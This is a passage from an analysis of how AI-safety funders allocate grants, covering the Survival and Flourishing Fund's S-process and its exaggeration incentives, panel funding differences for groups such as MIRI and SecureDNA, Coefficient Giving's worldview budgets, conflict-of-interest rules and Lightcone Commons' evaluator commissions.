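Funders have a good reason to follow the most enthusiastic specialist, who may know something that the rest of the panel doesn't. But this brings back the optimiser's curse, because that specialist is also the most likely to be mistaken in the applicant's favour. If twelve recommenders' errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest rating will be about 1.6 points too high on average.

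The Fund partly offsets this with a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", an imaginary panel member whose curves are the average of everyone's, with each person given equal influence. Suppose the donor in the example lets A and B direct $900,000 each and gives the synthetic mean $200,000. The synthetic mean's curve starts at 6 for the testing group and at 5 for the other two, so the whole $200,000 goes to the testing group.

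In the 2025 round, the synthetic mean directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. Its largest recommendation was $676,000 for the technical safety group FAR AI, while all the human recommenders together gave the group only $243,000. We would expect this pattern if many people liked FAR AI but few put it first.

### When a recommender gains by exaggerating

Under the S-process, a recommender who doubles every curve does not change how the money is allocated, because the order of their preferences stays the same and the donor decides how much money each recommender directs. This removes the most obvious reward for exaggeration, unless the donor is impressed by the higher numbers and trusts that recommender with more money.

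Someone can still benefit from exaggerating the value of one favourite. Suppose A and B both think that the first $1 million for the testing group is worth 10 per dollar and any more is worth nothing. A also values the technical lab at 8 per dollar, and B values the treaty institute at 8, however much money each receives. If both are honest, they split the cost of the testing group and have $500,000 each left for their favourites. If A claims that the lab is worth 12, A's full $1 million goes to the lab and B pays for the testing group alone, so A gets everything A wanted and the treaty institute gets nothing.

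If both recommenders exaggerate, the testing group gets nothing, and each recommender is worse off by their own values than if both had been honest (8 million instead of 14 million). Discussion may discourage exaggeration, since panel members have to defend their curves to one another. A donor who notices exaggeration can also trust that person less in the next round, but to notice it, the donor would have to know what the recommender really thought.

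Applicants also have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a recommender values the first dollar given to an applicant at 10, assumes that the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at the most the applicant could use, and values a dollar spent elsewhere at 5. The recommender will then give the applicant half of what it could use. An applicant that can credibly spend $400,000 gets $200,000, but if it persuades the recommender that it could use $1 million, it gets $500,000.

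The S-process does least to correct sincere bias. A recommender who honestly overrates technical safety will allocate their whole share of the money on that basis, and the donor can correct for this only when deciding how much that person should direct. Choosing recommenders from several fields limits the damage unless they all make the same mistake.

### $46,000 from one panel, $1,561,000 from another

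The 2025 round had three panels. Six people sat on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track, which focuses on AI and individual liberty, and three on the Fairness Track, which focuses on who benefits from AI. All of them could fund any applicant with a guaranteed place. They diverged widely:

| Applicant | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
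| PIBBSS, which supports AI safety research | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |

The 34-fold difference between the Freedom and Main panels' funding for MIRI shows who paid for it, not how much each panel valued it. In the example where A exaggerated, A gave the testing group nothing while rating it as highly as B did. Members of the Main panel may likewise have liked MIRI but found that others had already met most of its needs.

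The panels also directed very different amounts per member: about $4.7 million on the Freedom panel, $2.5 million on the Main panel and $0.6 million on the Fairness panel.

Conflict-of-interest rules may also have widened the gap. Two of the six Main panel members, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, run MIRI. In a 2021 round, recommenders declared their conflicts at the start and the panel voted on each one. Someone with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation, but had to stay out of the discussion and couldn't fund it. If that rule still applied in 2025, neither Soares nor Bourgon could have given MIRI anything. The Fund didn't mention the rule when it announced the results, so it is unclear whether the rule was in force.

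The previous year's results suggest that the rule isn't the whole explanation. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the Main panel gave MIRI nothing in 2024, when none of the panel's named members worked there (three others were anonymous). The Freedom panel gave MIRI $54,000, or 1.6% of the panel's money, compared with 11% in 2025. The panel's two named members, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, served in both years. MIRI's application, its need for money or the third member's opinion probably changed, since a fixed preference for MIRI's kind of work can't explain the jump.

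None of this shows that the recommenders were free of bias toward their own fields. To check for that bias, researchers would need each recommender's curves, which would show how highly the recommender rated technical and governance groups before anyone spent any money. The Fund allows recommenders to publish their own curves.

The choice of panel affects how much money each field gets. SecureDNA and SecureBio, another biosecurity group, received $2.25 million between them in 2025, $2.18 million of it from the Main panel. A donor who had trusted only the other two panels would have given biosecurity very little. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about 86% of the round went to AI and 7.5% to biosecurity.

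The S-process can also show what recommenders would fund with more money, which advisers rarely say. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulated adding $5 million to the budget. SecureBio would have received $780,000 of it, while MIRI, which got one of the largest grants in the actual round, would have received only $30,000. A small foundation could learn more from the simulated grants than from the original ones, though they would reflect any biases the recommenders had.

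### A second donor and an advisory panel

In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn, who had been the only donor in the 2024 and 2025 rounds. The number of recommenders stayed at twelve, but the panels' shares changed greatly:

| Money directed by | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $11.8M | $15.0M | $13.5M |
| Freedom Track | $3.3M | $14.0M | $31.2M |
| Fairness Track | $2.3M | $1.8M | $8.0M |
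| Synthetic mean | $1.7M | $3.6M | $10.4M |

The Freedom panel directed almost half of the money in 2026, nearly eight times the upper end of the Fund's estimate. The donors may have trusted the panel's members more, or the members may have found more they wanted to fund. Either way, the panel's name is a poor guide to what it funded. In 2025 it directed $14 million, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.1 million from all the panels combined.

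Having Moskovitz as a second donor should make the results depend less on one person's choice of advisers. But he is also the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, so the two largest sources of AI risk grants with published methods are now less independent of each other.

The Fund also gave objectors more influence in 2026. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the rounds, can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. According to the Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the company asked its panel of nine outside organisations for a positive or negative opinion on 30–35 disputed grants. The panel only advises, but early messages to recommenders wrongly implied that it could veto grants. Ethan Ashkie, the company's chief executive, took responsibility for the mistake. According to Manifund, Ashkie later acknowledged that the process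 had caused confusion, delays and a backlash, and that the company had declined to handle some grants that recommenders wanted.

This is a reasonable check on a system that lets one enthusiast fund almost anything, but it also gives advisers a new chance to act in their own interest. The company prefers advisers who are active in the same area as the grant. They know the work best but may compete with the applicant for money, so an organisation could gain by exaggerating the risks of a rival's project. The company tells recommenders how many opinions were positive and negative, but only its staff and the donors can see who gave them. This makes it easier for advisers to be candid, but harder for applicants to spot an unfair opinion.

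### Coefficient Giving's separate budgets

Coefficient Giving has a different way to keep one group of specialists from getting all the funding. In the 2016 essay *Worldview Diversification*, co-founder Holden Karnofsky proposed that the organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, put substantial money behind every worldview that seemed highly plausible, instead of giving it all to the one with the highest expected value. He used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as the belief that protecting future generations matters far more than helping people alive today.

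His reasons were that each cause has diminishing returns, and that people with different worldviews would probably agree to share the money if they didn't know in advance whose view would control it. He also argued that a funder with staff in several causes can expand quickly in any of them if its opinions change, and can advise a wider range of donors.

Specialists gain less from exaggerating when a funder gives each worldview its own budget. Suppose a funder gives equal credence to two worldviews. In the first, AI risk is a problem of size 10 and global health is a problem of size 1. In the second, AI risk has size 0 and global health still has size 1. Averaging the two gives AI risk 5 and global health 1, so with logarithmic returns the funder would put 83% of its money into AI risk. If AI specialists persuaded it that the 10 should be 30, that share would rise to 94%. A funder that gave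 each worldview half the budget would spend 50% on AI risk in both cases.

The risk is that the 10 is right and the funder has held back money from the more important cause. Specialists can also still gain by making their worldview seem more plausible, instead of claiming higher stakes within it. And the method doesn't help funders choose between technical safety and governance, because people in both fields usually share the worldview that puts AI risk first.

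Within AI risk, Coefficient Giving's staff make most of the choices. They usually find grants through their own research instead of waiting for applications, according to Manifund, so they decide which projects the organisation considers. Its grants range from $12,000 to $160 million. In September 2026 it launched a call for new AI safety organisations, which offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

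Coefficient Giving describes staff time as its main constraint, so hiring could determine the split between fields as much as any argument about priorities. If it commits $1 billion to AI in 2026, that is about $23 million for each of the 43 people on its AI teams. If a new hire handled an average amount, choosing a technical specialist instead of a governance specialist could redirect more than the example foundation's entire $10 million.

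Funders' staff don't earn a commission on grants, so they have less to gain from exaggeration than an applicant does. But a programme officer who makes a strong case for their field may get a larger budget and more colleagues. Programme officers also hear mostly from people who want grants. A second person normally has to approve each grant, but this is better at catching weak projects than at catching a mistaken belief that both people share.

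### What conflict rules can and can't prevent

Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, which predates the organisation's change of name, covers how staff should disclose and resolve conflicts, including when they investigate or recommend grants. Rules like this and the Fund's 2021 rule deal with ties to a particular organisation. A technical researcher with no connection to any applicant would comply with both, even if they greatly overrated technical safety. But a rule that barred people with careers in the field would exclude nearly everyone who can judge its projects.

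Coefficient Giving added a stricter financial rule in October 2026. By default, it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, will donate all their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is meant to keep the companies' success from affecting the funders' judgement about AI policy. The charity reports that Coefficient Giving expects to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars this way by the end of 2027.

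That removes one plausible reason to be lenient with those companies. A slight incentive remains, because Coefficient Giving also wants the malaria charity to do well. The rule also doesn't cover the donors' other wealth, and Chen suspects that a lot of both Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI. More importantly for the choice between fields, no specialist's opinion of technical safety depends on who owns the shares.

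The Astralis Foundation instead restricts who can fund it, taking no money from major AI companies or their employees, according to Manifund. This protects its independence from the companies but doesn't limit the influence of its own staff's preferences.

### Evaluators on commission

Lightcone Commons offers a version of the S-process to any donor. Its evaluators draw curves the same way the Fund's recommenders do, and each donor chooses which evaluators to follow. Donors can read all the applications and nearly all the evaluations before committing any money, and can simulate where their money would go. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round.

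This has the same weakness as the two-recommender example. Lightcone Commons says every donor would like to give last, after others have paid for the projects everybody wants. A donor who hides their interest in a popular project can still leave others to pay for it. Lightcone Commons calls its cost-splitting rule imperfect but "good enough".

Evaluators also have a financial stake that is unusual in philanthropy. They receive 2% of the money that donors allocate to them, though large donors pay a lower rate. An evaluator allocated $10 million would earn up to $200,000. The fee is the same for governance and technical grants, so it doesn't directly reward favouring a field. But an evaluator earns more by persuading donors that there are many excellent projects to fund now than by advising them to keep their money or spend it on malaria nets. The fee could therefore encourage the kind of exaggeration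 that all AI specialists share.

Paying evaluators well helps because careful assessment takes time and good specialists have other offers. A flat fee per evaluation would pay for that time without rewarding optimism, but evaluators might then rush.

Lightcone waived its fees on about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, an AI safety fund that is closing. The fund's managers are among the evaluators, so the waiver stops them from earning a commission on money they used to control. They still influence where the money goes, and the waiver can't correct any preference they have for one kind of work.

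Donors on the platform can see records of past evaluations, which gives evaluators a reason to protect their reputations. Lightcone hopes to run a round every month, so the records could grow quickly. After a few years, a donor might be able to tell which evaluators were regularly too optimistic about the projects they backed.
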